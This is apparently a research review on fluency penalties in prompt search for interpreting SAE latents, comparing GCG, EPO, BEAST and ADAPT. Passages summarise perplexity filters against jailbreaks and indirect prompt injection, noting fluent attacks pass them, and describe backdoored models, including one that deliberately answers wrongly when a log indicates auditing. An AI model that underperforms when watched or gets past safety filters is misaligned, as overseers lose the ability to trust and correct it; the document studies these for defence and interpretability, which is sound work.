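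On five small open models of the time, the windowed filter caught all the optimised prompts. The whole-prompt filter also caught them all on four models and missed 1% on the fifth, ChatGLM-6B, where only 4% of the attacks worked even without a filter.

The filters also rejected many ordinary instructions. On average, the whole-prompt filter flagged 6.3% of them and the windowed filter flagged 8.9%. The windowed figure ranged from 2.5% with ChatGLM to 16% with Guanaco, since each model's filter used that model's own perplexity scores. Jain and colleagues concluded that discarding so many ordinary requests would be untenable, and suggested passing flagged prompts to other defences instead.

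Harmless prompts can be hard to predict when they contain technical documentation, multilingual text or specialist jargon, according to *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026). Code, web addresses and mathematics can have the same effect, according to Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Google DeepMind's evaluation of defences for its Gemini models.

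The Google evaluation concerned indirect prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in an email or other document that the model reads while working for a user. The filter measured only the retrieved document, and the researchers set its threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless documents. In early tests on Gemini 1.5, when the attack method added random tokens, the filter caught 75% of the injections aimed at the Flash version and 69% of those aimed at the larger Pro version. It caught none of the injections from two methods that produce ordinary language.

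On Gemini 2.0, the filter barely helped. The table shows how often the most successful injection from each method worked.

| Attack method | No defence | Perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 98.6% | 97.8% |
| Ordinary language, first method | 100% | 99.8% |
| Ordinary language, second method | 96.8% | 65.4% |

The Gemini 1.5 figures give the share of injections that the filter caught, whereas the Gemini 2.0 figures describe only the best injection that each method found. The result for random tokens can differ from the earlier tests without contradicting them, because a filter can catch most injections and still miss the one that works best.

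Shi, Lin and colleagues consider even a 1% false-alarm rate high. Suppose one document in 10,000 contains an injection and the filter catches 75% of injections at that rate. In a million documents, it would flag 75 injections and about 10,000 harmless documents, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be genuine.

More recent evidence confirms that a perplexity filter detects little besides strange text. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) applied one to 3,000 records of fluent attacks at five thresholds, and it flagged none of them, although 346 of the attacks succeeded. The paper calls this a failure of deployment rather than design, because the filter does catch the gibberish prompts it was built for. Attackers can also evade such filters deliberately.

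### A threshold and a trade-off

A filter with a cross-entropy threshold of 6 would reject the first of the three "dog" prompts in the earlier table, which scores 8.8. It would accept the other two, at 5.3 and 4.5, and treat them as equally good. The fluency penalty `λC(t)` rejects nothing, and any of the three prompts can score best, depending on `λ`.

Some methods for feature visualisation combine the two. Cardoso and colleagues let the user choose a threshold `T` for their method, ADAPT, and penalise only the excess:

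`λ × max(0, C(t) − T)`

With `T = 6` and `λ = 3`, a prompt with a cross-entropy of 8 loses 6 points, while prompts at 5 and 3 lose nothing. Making an already fluent prompt more predictable therefore doesn't improve its score, which should make the search less likely to add probable but irrelevant fragments like "increa".

When comparing search methods, Graham and colleagues report each method's strongest result with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, a range based on human-written text. Like a perplexity filter, this rule accepts or rejects prompts by threshold, but its lower limit excludes repetitive text, which a filter would accept. It also differs in purpose, because it selects among the prompts that a search has produced. A wrong rejection therefore loses the researcher one candidate, whereas a wrong rejection by a filter leaves a person without an answer.

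A fluency penalty can still cause the same errors as a perplexity filter. If an SAE latent responds to web addresses or mathematical notation, the texts that naturally activate it may have high cross-entropy. The penalty then pushes the search away from the latent's ordinary inputs, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that the latent responds only to strange text.

### Output targets and internal targets

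Adversarial prompt search and feature visualisation can use nearly the same algorithm. According to Thompson and colleagues, the main difference is the target. An adversarial search looks for a prompt that leads to a particular kind of output, usually one that the model's developers trained it to avoid, whereas feature visualisation targets something inside the model.

Even a single specific output can have several internal causes. Cardoso and colleagues note that an adversarial prompt might suppress the model's internal signal for refusal, disrupt its attention to the request, or do both. The output alone does not show which happened. Many outputs may also count as success for a jailbreak, whereas the injections in the Google evaluation had to produce one specific action.

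Graham and colleagues give a harmless example. In a short story, a politician proposes a healthcare plan, and economists find it either "rash" or "sound". EPO had to rewrite one sentence so that the model would favour "rash". It wrote a nonsensical sentence containing "shingles" and "fever headache", which made "rash" more likely in its medical sense. The obvious solution was to make the politician careless. EPO's sentence met the target, but it reveals nothing about how the model represents hasty decisions.

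Their experiments with backdoored models suggest that an internal target can help. They trained models to behave abnormally when a trigger was present, then used EPO to search for the trigger by maximising the abnormal output. When the trigger was a one-token password, 5.1% of EPO's prompts contained it, compared with 2.5% for GCG. Neither method found a password of two or three tokens. With another set of models, EPO sometimes produced the abnormal behaviour without finding the trigger.

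One model gave wrong answers on purpose when a system log indicated that someone was auditing it. Searching for prompts that caused the wrong answers did not produce any text resembling such a log. Graham and colleagues trained a linear probe to find a direction inside the model that distinguishes texts with this trigger from texts without it. When EPO maximised activation along this direction, its prompts came much closer to the real trigger and caused the wrong answers in nearly 100% of cases.

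This comparison favours the internal target partly because the probe had to be trained on examples of the texts that the search was supposed to discover, so it already contained information about the trigger. The result therefore shows how useful a good internal target is, but not that researchers can find one without knowing what the trigger looks like.

Output searches also raise the question of which inputs should count. In *Eliciting Bad Contexts*, Irving, Bloom and Korbak (2025) want to find situations in which an apparently well-behaved model would misbehave. They point out that as long as jailbreaks exist, some input will always produce a bad output, even from a model that is "not misbehaving" in any interesting sense. In the comments, one participant asks for a definition that also restricts the inputs, so that it covers what a model does when nobody is trying to manipulate it. Fluency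 is a crude restriction of this kind, because it excludes gibberish but not fluent jailbreaks.

The table compares the three uses of cross-entropy.

| | Perplexity filter | Adversarial prompt search | Feature visualisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who applies the measure | A defender | An attacker, or a tester looking for weaknesses | A researcher |
| To what | Prompts and documents from other people | Candidates that the search generates | Candidates that the search generates |
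| When | Once, before the model responds | During the search, if fluency matters | During the search, and sometimes when selecting results |
| Form | Threshold | Usually a trade-off | Usually a trade-off, sometimes with a threshold |
| Target | None | An output | A unit, direction or SAE latent |
| Cost of being too strict | An honest user gets no answer | The search misses prompts that produce the output | The search misses strong activations, and the feature may seem inactive |
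| Cost of being too lenient | An attack reaches the model | A filter may reject the result, or a tester may find a failure that ordinary use would never cause | The result may be unreadable or activate the feature for an unusual reason |

### Do the adversarial reasons for fluency carry over?

Cardoso and colleagues question whether feature visualisation needs fluent prompts at all. They say that adversarial searches usually enforce fluency to get past perplexity filters and to find prompts similar to the model's training data. They argue that these reasons do not obviously apply to feature visualisation, for two reasons of their own:

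- No filter stands between the researcher and the model.
- The researcher names the internal site in advance. An adversarial search may need extra constraints to favour one internal mechanism over another, but a search that targets a latent already specifies what should become active.

A researcher with access to a model's internal activations can run any string of tokens through it, including one with a perplexity of 150,000, and so does not need fluency to evade detection. That need arises only if the researcher plans to send the finished prompt through someone else's filter, which goes beyond feature visualisation.

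The argument about the internal site is weaker. Measuring the activation guarantees that the chosen latent is active, but not that it is active for its usual reason, since many different calculations in earlier layers can produce the same activation. Measuring at a particular site still narrows the possibilities, because only the layers up to that site matter.

Thompson and colleagues found that the prompt "Created // any percentage omissions, example f.ie." activates the "example" neuron at 7.43. They think it is probably an adversarial attack on the parts of the network that detect "example" and "i.e.", even though their search targeted a neuron and not an output. A fluent prompt ending in "so for example" reaches almost the same activation, 7.34. A researcher could not tell from the activation alone that the two prompts may work differently. Thompson and colleagues would like future searches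 to look deliberately for prompts that activate the same feature through different parts of the network.

### How unrelated features can add up

Superposition offers another way to activate a latent for the wrong reason. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) describe how this works. If features share directions, the reading for a target feature is approximately

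`a + Σ aᵢεᵢ`

where `a` is the strength of the target feature itself, `aᵢ` is the strength of another feature, and `εᵢ` is the overlap between that feature's direction and the target's. The sum runs over all the other features.

Suppose every overlap is either 0.05 or −0.05. In an ordinary text, 20 other features might be present, each at strength 1. Their contributions mostly cancel, and the sum is typically about √20 × 0.05, or 0.22. A network can learn to ignore such small readings by subtracting a constant. But if a search finds an input with 200 features at strength 1 that all overlap positively with the target, the sum is 200 × 0.05 = 10, the same reading the target feature would produce at strength 10, even though it is absent.

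Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on small artificial networks that represent 100 features with 20 units. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to disrupt with small changes to the input, and training the networks to resist such changes reduced superposition. The evidence from ResNet18, an image classifier, is less direct because nobody can measure superposition exactly. SAEs reconstructed the activations of its more resistant versions more accurately, which suggests less superposition in those versions.

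These experiments do not show that EPO or GCG activates language-model latents in this way. A 12-token prompt may be too short to combine hundreds of small effects, whereas an image has thousands of pixels to adjust. Cardoso and colleagues acknowledge that latents can interfere with one another, especially when activations are low. That makes sense because a stronger false reading requires more or larger overlaps. Their argument about naming the site is therefore safer for prompts that produce very high activations than for those that produce lower ones.

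SAE latents are also sensitive to tiny changes in the input. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that such changes could manipulate the latents in most of the situations they tested, without notably affecting the language model's own activations. A search can therefore activate a latent while changing little in the model, in which case it has found a weakness in the SAE and not a property of the model.

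Fluency may reduce these problems, because training keeps interference small on ordinary inputs and fluent text is closer to them, but it does not rule them out. Thompson and colleagues also class the prompt "priced in relation to the previous price (ie example, if" as adversarial, although its cross-entropy of 3.81 is almost exactly average for the Pile. A more direct check would be to compare which other features are active for the constructed prompt and for dataset examples. If the prompt activates many features that the examples do not, the researcher has reason to suspect interference, however fluent the text is.

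### Inputs that could occur in use

The other reason to require fluency is to find inputs that a model might really receive. Graham and colleagues argue that fluent inputs are more likely to occur in deployment, harder to detect, more revealing of the underlying mechanisms, and more representative of general patterns. Being hard to detect matters only to someone who has to get past a detector. The other three advantages could apply just as well to feature visualisation, though Graham and colleagues present them as assumptions and did not test them separately.

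Almost any exact twelve-token text is extremely improbable, even a fluent one. The fluent "so for example" prompt has a cross-entropy of 3.48, so its probability under Pythia-12B is `e^(−12 × 3.48)`, or less than one in 10^18. Nobody is likely to type that exact sentence, but it is useful because the phrase that activates the neuron also appears in many sentences that people do write.

How much this matters depends on the researcher's goal. Someone checking whether a latent for fraud will activate in a customer-service system needs to know about the messages customers send. Someone studying how the "example" neuron works may learn more from a rare misspelling such as "exmaple". A strong fluency penalty would help with the first task but could hide the most useful evidence for the second.

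## Does fluency help the search reach strong activations?

According to the regularisation hypothesis introduced earlier, a fluency penalty should help a search reach higher activations by keeping it out of poor local optima. To test it, a researcher runs the same search twice with the same amount of computation. One run maximises `f(t)` and returns a prompt `t₀`. The other maximises `f(t) − λC(t)` and returns a prompt `t₁`. The hypothesis is that for some `λ` above zero, and for most features,

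`f(t₁) > f(t₀)`

Both sides are plain activations, without the penalty.

### How a penalty can free a search or trap it

A fluency penalty helps the search escape a local optimum if the prompts along the way out are more fluent than the one where it is stuck. The table shows two invented examples for a search that changes one token at a time and accepts a change only if the score rises. In both, two changes lead to a prompt with an activation of 9.

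| Example | Prompt | Activation | Cross-entropy | Score, `λ = 0` | Score, `λ = 0.5` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path through more fluent text | Start | 5 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| | After one swap | 4 | 7 | 4 | 0.5 |
| | After two swaps | 9 | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| Path through less fluent text | Start | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| | After one swap | 4 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| | After two swaps | 9 | 7 | 9 | 5.5 |

On the path through more fluent text, the first swap lowers the activation from 5 to 4, so a search without a penalty rejects it and stays at 5. With `λ = 0.5`, the gain in fluency outweighs the loss in activation, and the search reaches 9. On the path through less fluent text, the unpenalised search climbs from 3 to 4 to 9, while the penalised search stays at its starting prompt. Whether a penalty helps on average therefore depends on which kind of path is more common, and only experiments can determine that.

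For some latents, the search may have no gradual path to a strong activation. Cardoso and colleagues compare the search to looking for a needle in a haystack when a latent responds to a single token, because the activation may hardly change until the search happens to try that token. A fluency penalty does guide the search, but toward predictable text, regardless of what the latent responds to.

Many GCG runs stop well short of the activation the same search can reach. When Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG three times from the same starting prompt, the best and worst results typically differed by a fifth of the strongest dataset example's activation.

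### Adding the penalty to GCG

Cardoso and colleagues tested the hypothesis by adding a fluency penalty to GCG and changing nothing else. They used 50 SAE latents from the later layers of Gemma 2 2B, most of them difficult. They defined a latent's hardness as the inverse of its activation ratio, averaged over every round of an earlier GCG run. A latent on which GCG averaged a quarter of the best dataset example's activation therefore has a hardness of 4. They sorted the latents into five groups by hardness and picked 5 from the easiest group, rising to 15 from the hardest. This selection makes any benefit easier to detect, because a penalty can improve little on easy latents.

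Raising the weight `λ` from 0.3 to 1, 3 and 9 lowered the activations across the whole set, contrary to the hypothesis.

The experiment does not rule out that a fluency penalty helps when used only early in the search. The penalty applied until the last round, so a run that had escaped a poor local optimum could still sacrifice activation for fluency afterwards. Dropping the penalty for the final rounds would separate the benefit of escaping from the activation lost by staying fluent.

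EPO also uses the penalty differently, since prompts selected at several values of `λ` share one pool of candidates. Thompson and colleagues say that this variety, together with restarts, helps EPO avoid local optima. That could be true even if any single fixed penalty hinders the search, because changing a fluent prompt might lead to a less fluent one with a higher activation. But they did not test this part of the design separately, and they also report that single-token swaps get trapped when the search optimises for fluency.

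As with the neurons in Pythia-12B, the same `λ` affects different latents differently. In Gemma 2 2B, the strongest activations tend to be much higher in later layers. Suppose one latent reaches 10 on its best dataset example and another reaches 100. With `λ = 3`, lowering the cross-entropy from 10 to 5 adds as much to the objective as 15 units of activation. That is more than the first latent's maximum on the dataset, but only 15% of the second's. Thompson and colleagues warn that their settings suit targets on about the same scale as cross-entropy. Dividing each latent's activation by its value on the best dataset example before subtracting the penalty would make the weights comparable. Without this step, the penalty in a test on many latents will be weak for some and overwhelming for others.

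### Penalties in other prompt searches

A search for prompts that imitate other prompts gave a similar result. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) took 100 ordinary instructions, such as "Name two ways to aerate soil", and had the language model Vicuna-7B write 100 responses to each. For each instruction, they then used GCG to look for a different prompt that made the same responses as likely as possible. They measured success by the KL divergence between the responses to the two prompts, which is zero for a perfect match. The resulting "evil twins" work much like the original instructions but are mostly gibberish.

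A fluency penalty made the match to the original worse on 70% of the instructions. Individual comparisons are noisy because each run started from one of five prompts that GPT-4 had suggested, and the two runs did not always start from the same one. For a question about the first use of atomic weapons, the penalised run ended with the better match (0.7 against 4.4), but it had also started much closer (6.3 against 28.3). For a customer service task, both runs started from the same prompt at 8.6, and the unpenalised run ended closer (0.9 against 1.7).

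Melamed and colleagues also tried restricting the vocabulary, a constraint that does not compete with the main goal. They removed about 15,000 of the 32,000 tokens, keeping only those that appeared in a collection of English texts. The prompts contained fewer strange characters, and the match was not significantly better or worse.

By contrast, an older experiment in *Toward Human Readable Prompt Tuning* found that adding a fluency term improved prompts that help GPT-2 Large label texts. Accuracy rose from 87.6% to 88.9% on film reviews, from 75.3% to 86.4% on Amazon reviews and from 74.6% to 76.4% on news topics. The term had a weight of only 0.003, the smallest of the five tried. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (2023) used the same weight with a different search method and found almost no difference on GPT-2 Large, with 88.05% accuracy with the term and 88.12% without it. When the same prompts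 ran on four other models, the fluent versions did slightly better on each, but by less than the variation between runs.

These accuracy results may have little bearing on activation. A prompt can overfit the examples used in the search and do worse on new ones, and a fluency term may limit this. In feature visualisation, the search measures the activation of the same prompt it returns, so there is no such overfitting to limit.

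### Fluent starting prompts and likely replacements

Naturalness can also influence where a search starts and which changes are tested. Like a change of coordinates for images, this does not alter the objective.

On their 50 mostly difficult latents, Cardoso and colleagues compared a fluent starting prompt, written by a language model, with one made of random tokens. They ran GCG three times from each, and the fluent one led to the higher activation in 62% of configurations.

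This advantage is modest, and the comparison probably exaggerates it. Cardoso and colleagues chose these two prompts because, in an earlier test of six starting prompts, the fluent one had produced the highest average activation and the random one the lowest. The average difference between fluent and random starts may therefore be smaller than the difference measured here.

The effect was much larger in the search for evil twins. Starting from GPT-4's suggestion gave a better match than starting from arbitrary tokens on 90% of the instructions. Even with the fluency penalty, which made matches worse, starting from a suggestion beat an unpenalised search from arbitrary tokens on 69% of them. But GPT-4 had read the 100 responses before making its suggestions, so its prompts were on the right topic as well as fluent, and the experiment does not separate these advantages. In feature visualisation,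 the closest equivalent would be to start from a dataset example rather than from unrelated fluent text.

A language model can also propose the changes. BEAST, a search that other researchers introduced in 2024 for adversarial prompts, builds a prompt from left to right without using gradients. The version that Cardoso and colleagues tested keeps 128 prompts, extends each in 32 ways by adding one token that the model considers likely to come next, and keeps the best 128 of the resulting 4,096. Every token was therefore a plausible continuation when the search added it, even though the search has no fluency penalty.

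GCG reached a higher activation than BEAST on 56.4% of 486 latents. GCG did better in the early layers and BEAST slightly better in the last ones, and each often succeeded where the other failed. BEAST can only add to the end of a prompt, which is a weakness because these tests measure the activation at the last token. If a latent responds only to the word "foo", BEAST has to add "foo" again at every step to keep the activation high, and ends up with "foo foo foo". A better prompt might keep one "foo" at the end and improve the words before it.

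### How ADAPT works

ADAPT combines these ideas with gradient-based swaps. In the tests by Cardoso and colleagues, it worked as follows:

1. Start three separate groups of prompts from single tokens. Lengthen them step by step with tokens that the model considers likely, and keep the prompts with the highest activations. Unlike BEAST, the search can insert tokens in the middle as well as at the end.
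2. Take the ten best prompts from this stage into the main search.
3. In each of 25 rounds, choose at random between GCG's gradient shortlist and the model's own predictions as the source of replacement tokens.
4. Score every candidate by its activation minus a penalty on any cross-entropy above the threshold.
5. Keep the two best prompts in each group. Give the remaining places to the candidates that improved most, but limit how many places one group can take.
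6. At the end, return the prompt with the highest activation.

The groups stay separate because a search that always keeps the best prompts overall soon fills up with small variations on one of them. If that prompt is near a poor local optimum, the whole search gets stuck there.

The weight of the penalty rises during the run according to

`λ(t) = λ_max / (1 + e^(−s(t − t_mid)))`

where `t` is the round, `t_mid` is the round at which the weight reaches half its maximum, and `s` sets how quickly it rises. Cardoso and colleagues used a maximum of 3. If `t_mid` were 15 and `s` were 0.5, the weight would be 0.02 in round 5, 1.5 in round 15 and 2.98 in round 25. The search would explore almost freely at first and feel the penalty only after it had found a promising region.

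ADAPT uses the penalty to choose which prompts to keep after each round, but not to choose the final prompt. If a gibberish prompt and a fluent prompt both remain at the end, ADAPT returns whichever has the higher activation.

Cardoso and colleagues compared ADAPT with GCG, EPO and BEAST on 486 latents, 81 from each of six layers of Gemma 2 2B. ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4% of the latents, EPO on 78.6% and BEAST on 84.0%. Its average activation ratio matched or exceeded that of every other method at every layer.

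This is strong evidence for ADAPT but weak evidence about the effect of the fluency penalty. ADAPT also differs from GCG in its starting prompts, replacement tokens and separate groups, and the paper doesn't give results for ADAPT without the penalty. Since a constant penalty made GCG worse, the other changes are more likely to explain the improvement. The complementary failures of GCG and BEAST support this reading, because ADAPT can use both gradients and likely tokens, and so can rely on one where the other fails.

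### Rewriting several tokens at once

A language model can also rewrite a whole prompt, which gets around the problem that single swaps cannot replace a word made of two tokens. Graham and colleagues built two versions of EPO on this idea and tested them in ContextBench, their collection of tasks for methods that modify text. Its activation task covers 205 SAE latents from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, which they picked by hand to vary in three ways:

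- how often the latent is active
- how many different words activate it
- whether it responds to single tokens or to longer stretches of text

Every 50 rounds, EPO-Assist gives GPT-4o its current prompts, ranked by activation. GPT-4o looks for patterns and writes new prompts, some of which must be grammatical paraphrases of those with the highest activations. EPO-Assist adds the new prompts to the others and continues the search.

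EPO-Inpainting edits individual prompts every 15 rounds. It freezes the quarter of the tokens with the highest activations, then each remaining token with a probability of 25%. LLaDA, a language model that fills gaps using the text on both sides, replaces the rest. In a 36-token prompt, this keeps 9 strongly activating tokens and about 7 others, and replaces about 20. The randomly frozen tokens help keep the prompt grammatical.

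The table gives average activation ratios for the 102 latents from Gemma. GPT-4o alone received a description of each latent and its dataset examples, but no feedback from a search.

| Method | Outputs with cross-entropy from 3 to 9 | All outputs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| GCG | 2.11 | 2.18 |
| EPO | 3.11 | 3.33 |
| EPO-Assist | 3.56 | 3.54 |
| EPO-Inpainting | 3.79 | 3.81 |

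EPO-Inpainting and EPO-Assist both have higher average activations than EPO even when all outputs are counted, so they find stronger prompts as well as more readable ones. The improvement is uncertain, though. Among outputs within the cross-entropy range, EPO-Inpainting beat EPO on 60% of latents (95% confidence interval about 50% to 70%) and lost on 37%. EPO-Assist beat EPO on 57% (interval 47% to 66%).

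The gains may also come from knowledge rather than fluency. If the strongest prompts all mention diseases, for example, GPT-4o can suggest a disease that the search has not tried. GPT-4o without a search did far worse than any other method, so fluent writing with some knowledge of the latent was not enough by itself. Combining GPT-4o with a search seems to work best when many different words activate a latent, perhaps because a rewritten prompt can then activate it in many ways.

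More recent evidence suggests that rewriting can make a prompt work more widely without improving the score that the search optimises. Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, modified GCG to find 20 tokens that, when placed after an English question, make a model answer in German. The target was the activations that the model would have if a direction for "answer in German" were added directly to its internal state. The same tokens had to work for all 20 training questions. In one version, GPT-5.5 rewrote the tokens as fluent text halfway through the 250 rounds, and the search then continued as before.

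With Gemma 2 2B, rewriting raised the success rate from 90% to 95% on the training questions and from 73% to 97% on 30 new ones, but the final match to the target activations was about the same. With Llama 3.1 8B as the rewriter, the success rate on the new questions was only 83%. When GPT-5.5 rewrote the tokens only after the last round, the success rate was 70%, so the swaps made after rewriting were important to the method. Akar suggests that the rewritten text gave the search a new starting point.

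Each figure comes from a single random seed, so part of the difference could be chance. But the pattern resembles the accuracy gains in *Toward Human Readable Prompt Tuning*, where fluency may have helped prompts work on new texts. This could be useful to a researcher who wants a phrase that activates a latent in many contexts, but it is less relevant to finding the single strongest prompt.

### Why EPO wins one comparison and loses another

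The two largest comparisons of EPO and GCG seem to contradict each other. Graham and colleagues found that EPO reached a higher activation on 92.4% of latents, while Cardoso and colleagues found that GCG did so on 63.2%. Both studies used latents from Gemma 2 2B but set up the searches differently and counted different outputs.

| | ContextBench | ADAPT tests |
|---|---|---|
| Result | EPO wins on 92.4% | GCG wins on 63.2% |
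| Outputs that count | Cross-entropy from 3 to 9 | All |
| Prompts in GCG | One per run, three runs | Six independent prompts |
| Prompts in EPO | Eight per run, three runs | Six with a shared pool |
| Rounds | 150 | 50 |
| Prompt length | 36 tokens | 10 for GCG, 8 to 15 for EPO |
| Activation measured at | The strongest token | The last token |

The limits on cross-entropy explain part of the disagreement. In ContextBench, 90% of EPO's outputs had a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, compared with 41% of GCG's. GCG had no output in this range for 22 of the 102 Gemma latents, so the 92.4% describes at most 80 latents. These limits exclude GCG's less fluent prompts however strongly they activate the latent, whereas Cardoso and colleagues count them in full.

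Such a rule reversed a ranking in a smaller experiment on ContextBench's story task (the one with "rash" and "sound"). EPO-Assist shifted the model's prediction towards the chosen word by an average of 2.18 with GPT-4o as its assistant and 1.71 with GPT-4o-mini. But GPT-4o-mini produced more fluent sentences, and it won 60% of the time when only outputs with a cross-entropy from 3 to 9 counted.

Still, the rule cannot explain all of the disagreement, because EPO's average activation ratio in ContextBench was also higher when all outputs counted (3.33 against 2.18). Much of the rest may come from the number of independent attempts. In the ADAPT tests, GCG improved six prompts separately and returned the best. EPO also kept six prompts, but the descendants of one prompt can take all six places, so a run is closer to a single attempt. If one attempt finds a latent's pattern 30% of the time,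 at least one of six independent attempts would find it 88% of the time (`1 − 0.7⁶`).

Graham and colleagues removed this advantage. They ran GCG as a version of EPO with a single prompt, so both methods had three independent runs per latent. If each prompt produced the same number of candidates, EPO tested eight times as many candidates per round as GCG. EPO's higher average could therefore come from its larger search rather than from the penalty.

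The short runs in the ADAPT tests may also have limited EPO's results. Thompson and colleagues originally used 300 rounds, six times as many. EPO also divided its search among values of `λ` from 0.1 to 15, while GCG spent every round on activation alone. But more rounds might not have changed the ranking. In one EPO run that Thompson and colleagues tracked, much of the later progress was at lower cross-entropy, so a longer run might mainly have improved the fluent prompts.

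The ranking also depends on how a study measures activation across a text. The 92.4% figure is for the highest activation at any token. When Graham and colleagues instead optimised and compared the average activation over all tokens, with the same limits on cross-entropy, GCG beat EPO on 68.4% of latents. They prefer the highest activation as a target, partly because the dataset examples they used for comparison had also been selected by highest activation.

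## Do fluent prompts tell people more about a feature?

A strong activation is useful only if someone can work out what caused it. According to the interpretability hypothesis, fluent prompts make this easier. The evidence is hard to weigh, because people can mean three different things when they call a prompt interpretable:

- **It reads well.** People find it grammatical and natural.
- **It reveals the feature.** Someone who has studied it can predict which other texts will activate the feature.
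- **It resembles the dataset examples.** It has the same words or topics as the real texts with the highest activations.

A prompt can reveal what a feature responds to without being fluent. "Select Correspond with Source (For exampl," is barely English, but it shows that the "example" neuron in Pythia-12B responds to a misspelling. A fluent prompt can also reveal nothing. Graham and colleagues found that "Japanese women embody and project strength and" made one of their backdoored models give wrong answers, although the phrase has no obvious connection with the password the model was trained to react to. Even a prompt that resembles the dataset examples may not help. If all the dataset examples for a latent are French texts about cooking, another one doesn't show whether the latent responds to the language or the subject.

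### What cross-entropy says about readability

Graham and colleagues checked whether cross-entropy matches how fluent people find text. They took 80 rewritten sentences from their story task, 20 from each of four methods, and asked five people to rate them from 0 (incoherent) to 5 (perfectly natural). Ranking the sentences by average rating gave nearly the same order as ranking them by cross-entropy, with a rank correlation of 0.94, where 1 means identical orders.

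This is good evidence that cross-entropy separates gibberish from ordinary prose. But the participants judged only how the sentences read, not whether they revealed anything about the model.

The correlation is probably also lower among prompts of similar fluency. The four methods included GPT-4o, which writes normal sentences, and plain EPO, whose sentences are often broken. A measure that separates these extremes can score well even if it ranks the prompts in between poorly. Averaging over five raters also hides individual disagreement. The averages had a reliability of 0.95, which corresponds to about 0.79 for a single rater.

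Older research shows that the relationship reverses when text becomes too predictable. In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) asked 146 people to rate 100 continuations of real texts, chosen to cover a wide range of probabilities under a language model. Ratings rose with probability up to a log-probability of about −58 and then fell. That is a cross-entropy of about 1.9 for a continuation of 30 tokens, the length in their main experiments.

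One of their texts complains about a company's phone menu. The table shows three continuations, with cross-entropy calculated for 30 tokens.

| Continuation | Log-probability | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsense with invented names and an email address | −229 | 7.6 |
| A reasonable continuation of the complaint | −86 | 2.9 |
| The opening sentence repeated | −23 | 0.8 |

The exact turning point does not apply to EPO, because these continuations followed 20 words of context, which makes any text easier to predict. But the danger is greater for a search than for ordinary text generation, because a search with a large `λ` pushes the text towards that point, while fewer than 0.5% of the texts that Zhang and colleagues sampled were beyond it.

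A recent result also suggests that predictable text is not necessarily good. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) compared 300 human ratings of text quality with the scores of detectors for machine-written text, which mainly recognise text limited to likely words. The correlation was only 0.097, too small to distinguish from zero. Text from beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations, had the lowest average rating, 2.00 out of 5, compared with 3.26 for human writing. This doesn't contradict the 0.94, because a detector's score is not cross-entropy, but it shows how much the choice of texts and the question put to the raters can matter.

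Cross-entropy also depends on what a text is about. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) points out that "He went to the store" should be more probable than "Cordelia went to the store", although both are grammatical, because people write about an unnamed man far more often than about someone called Cordelia. For a text that expresses a single message, the log-probability splits into two parts:

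`ln p(text) = ln p(message) + ln p(wording | message)`

Only the second part depends on how well the text is written. Suppose that in a six-token sentence, "Cordelia" has a surprise of 12 and "He" has a surprise of 4, and the other tokens are equally predictable with either word. Using the name instead of "He" then raises the cross-entropy by 8/6, or about 1.3, without making the sentence harder to read.

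A fluency penalty based on cross-entropy works against features with rare subject matter. If an SAE latent responds to an obscure disease, the penalty lowers the score of every prompt that names the disease, however well written it is. Cross-entropy is a fairer measure of fluency when it compares two prompts with the same content.

### How people rated the prompts

Cardoso and colleagues had three raters, one of them an author of the paper, judge whether prompts showed what a latent responds to. The prompts were for 60 latents from Gemma 2 2B. Fifty were the mostly difficult latents from the penalty experiment. The researchers added 10 more with activation ratios above 1 to see whether very high activations lead to understandable prompts.

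For each latent, the raters saw three prompts in random order: one from GCG, one from GCG with a fluency penalty of `λ = 1`, and one from ADAPT. They also saw the model's three most likely next tokens after each prompt, because some latents are easier to recognise from what the model would write next. The prompts appeared beside dataset examples and an explanation of the latent. The authors wrote the explanations themselves, since the pattern behind some latents is hard to infer from examples alone.

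The raters used this scale:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | No recognisable pattern |
| 2 | The right general subject, but otherwise unintelligible |
| 3 | The pattern makes sense to someone who knows the explanation, but is not clear from the prompt alone |
| 4 | The pattern is clear but differs from the dataset examples, for instance because it is in another language |
| 5 | The pattern is obvious and closely matches the dataset examples |

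Agreement between raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.650. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, so the raters disagreed about 35% as much as they would have by chance. Social scientists commonly treat 0.8 as reliable and 0.667 as the minimum for tentative conclusions, so this result is slightly below the minimum. Such disagreement mostly adds noise, which makes a real difference between methods harder to detect but is unlikely to create a false one.

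For plain GCG, prompts with higher activations received higher ratings (correlation 0.645). Activation accounts for about 42% of the variation in ratings (0.645²), even though GCG does not optimise for fluency. Prompts that activated a latent more strongly than its best dataset example did were nearly always understandable. The relationship was less clear at lower activations.

Adding the fluency penalty to GCG made no significant difference to the ratings. The scores had nearly the same distribution as before, with perhaps slightly fewer at the extremes. ADAPT's prompts received significantly higher ratings than GCG's.

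Cardoso and colleagues conclude that maximising activation recovers meaningful patterns rather than merely exploiting artefacts. Their study supports this for strong activations. It provides no evidence that a fluency penalty makes prompts easier to interpret, but it is too limited to rule that out.

### How far the ratings can be trusted

The result for the penalty comes from a single weight, `λ = 1`, which may have been too weak. The 50 main latents come from later layers, where activations tend to be large, so the penalty might barely change the prompt. Cardoso and colleagues do not report the cross-entropy of the rated prompts, so it is unclear how much more fluent the penalty made them.

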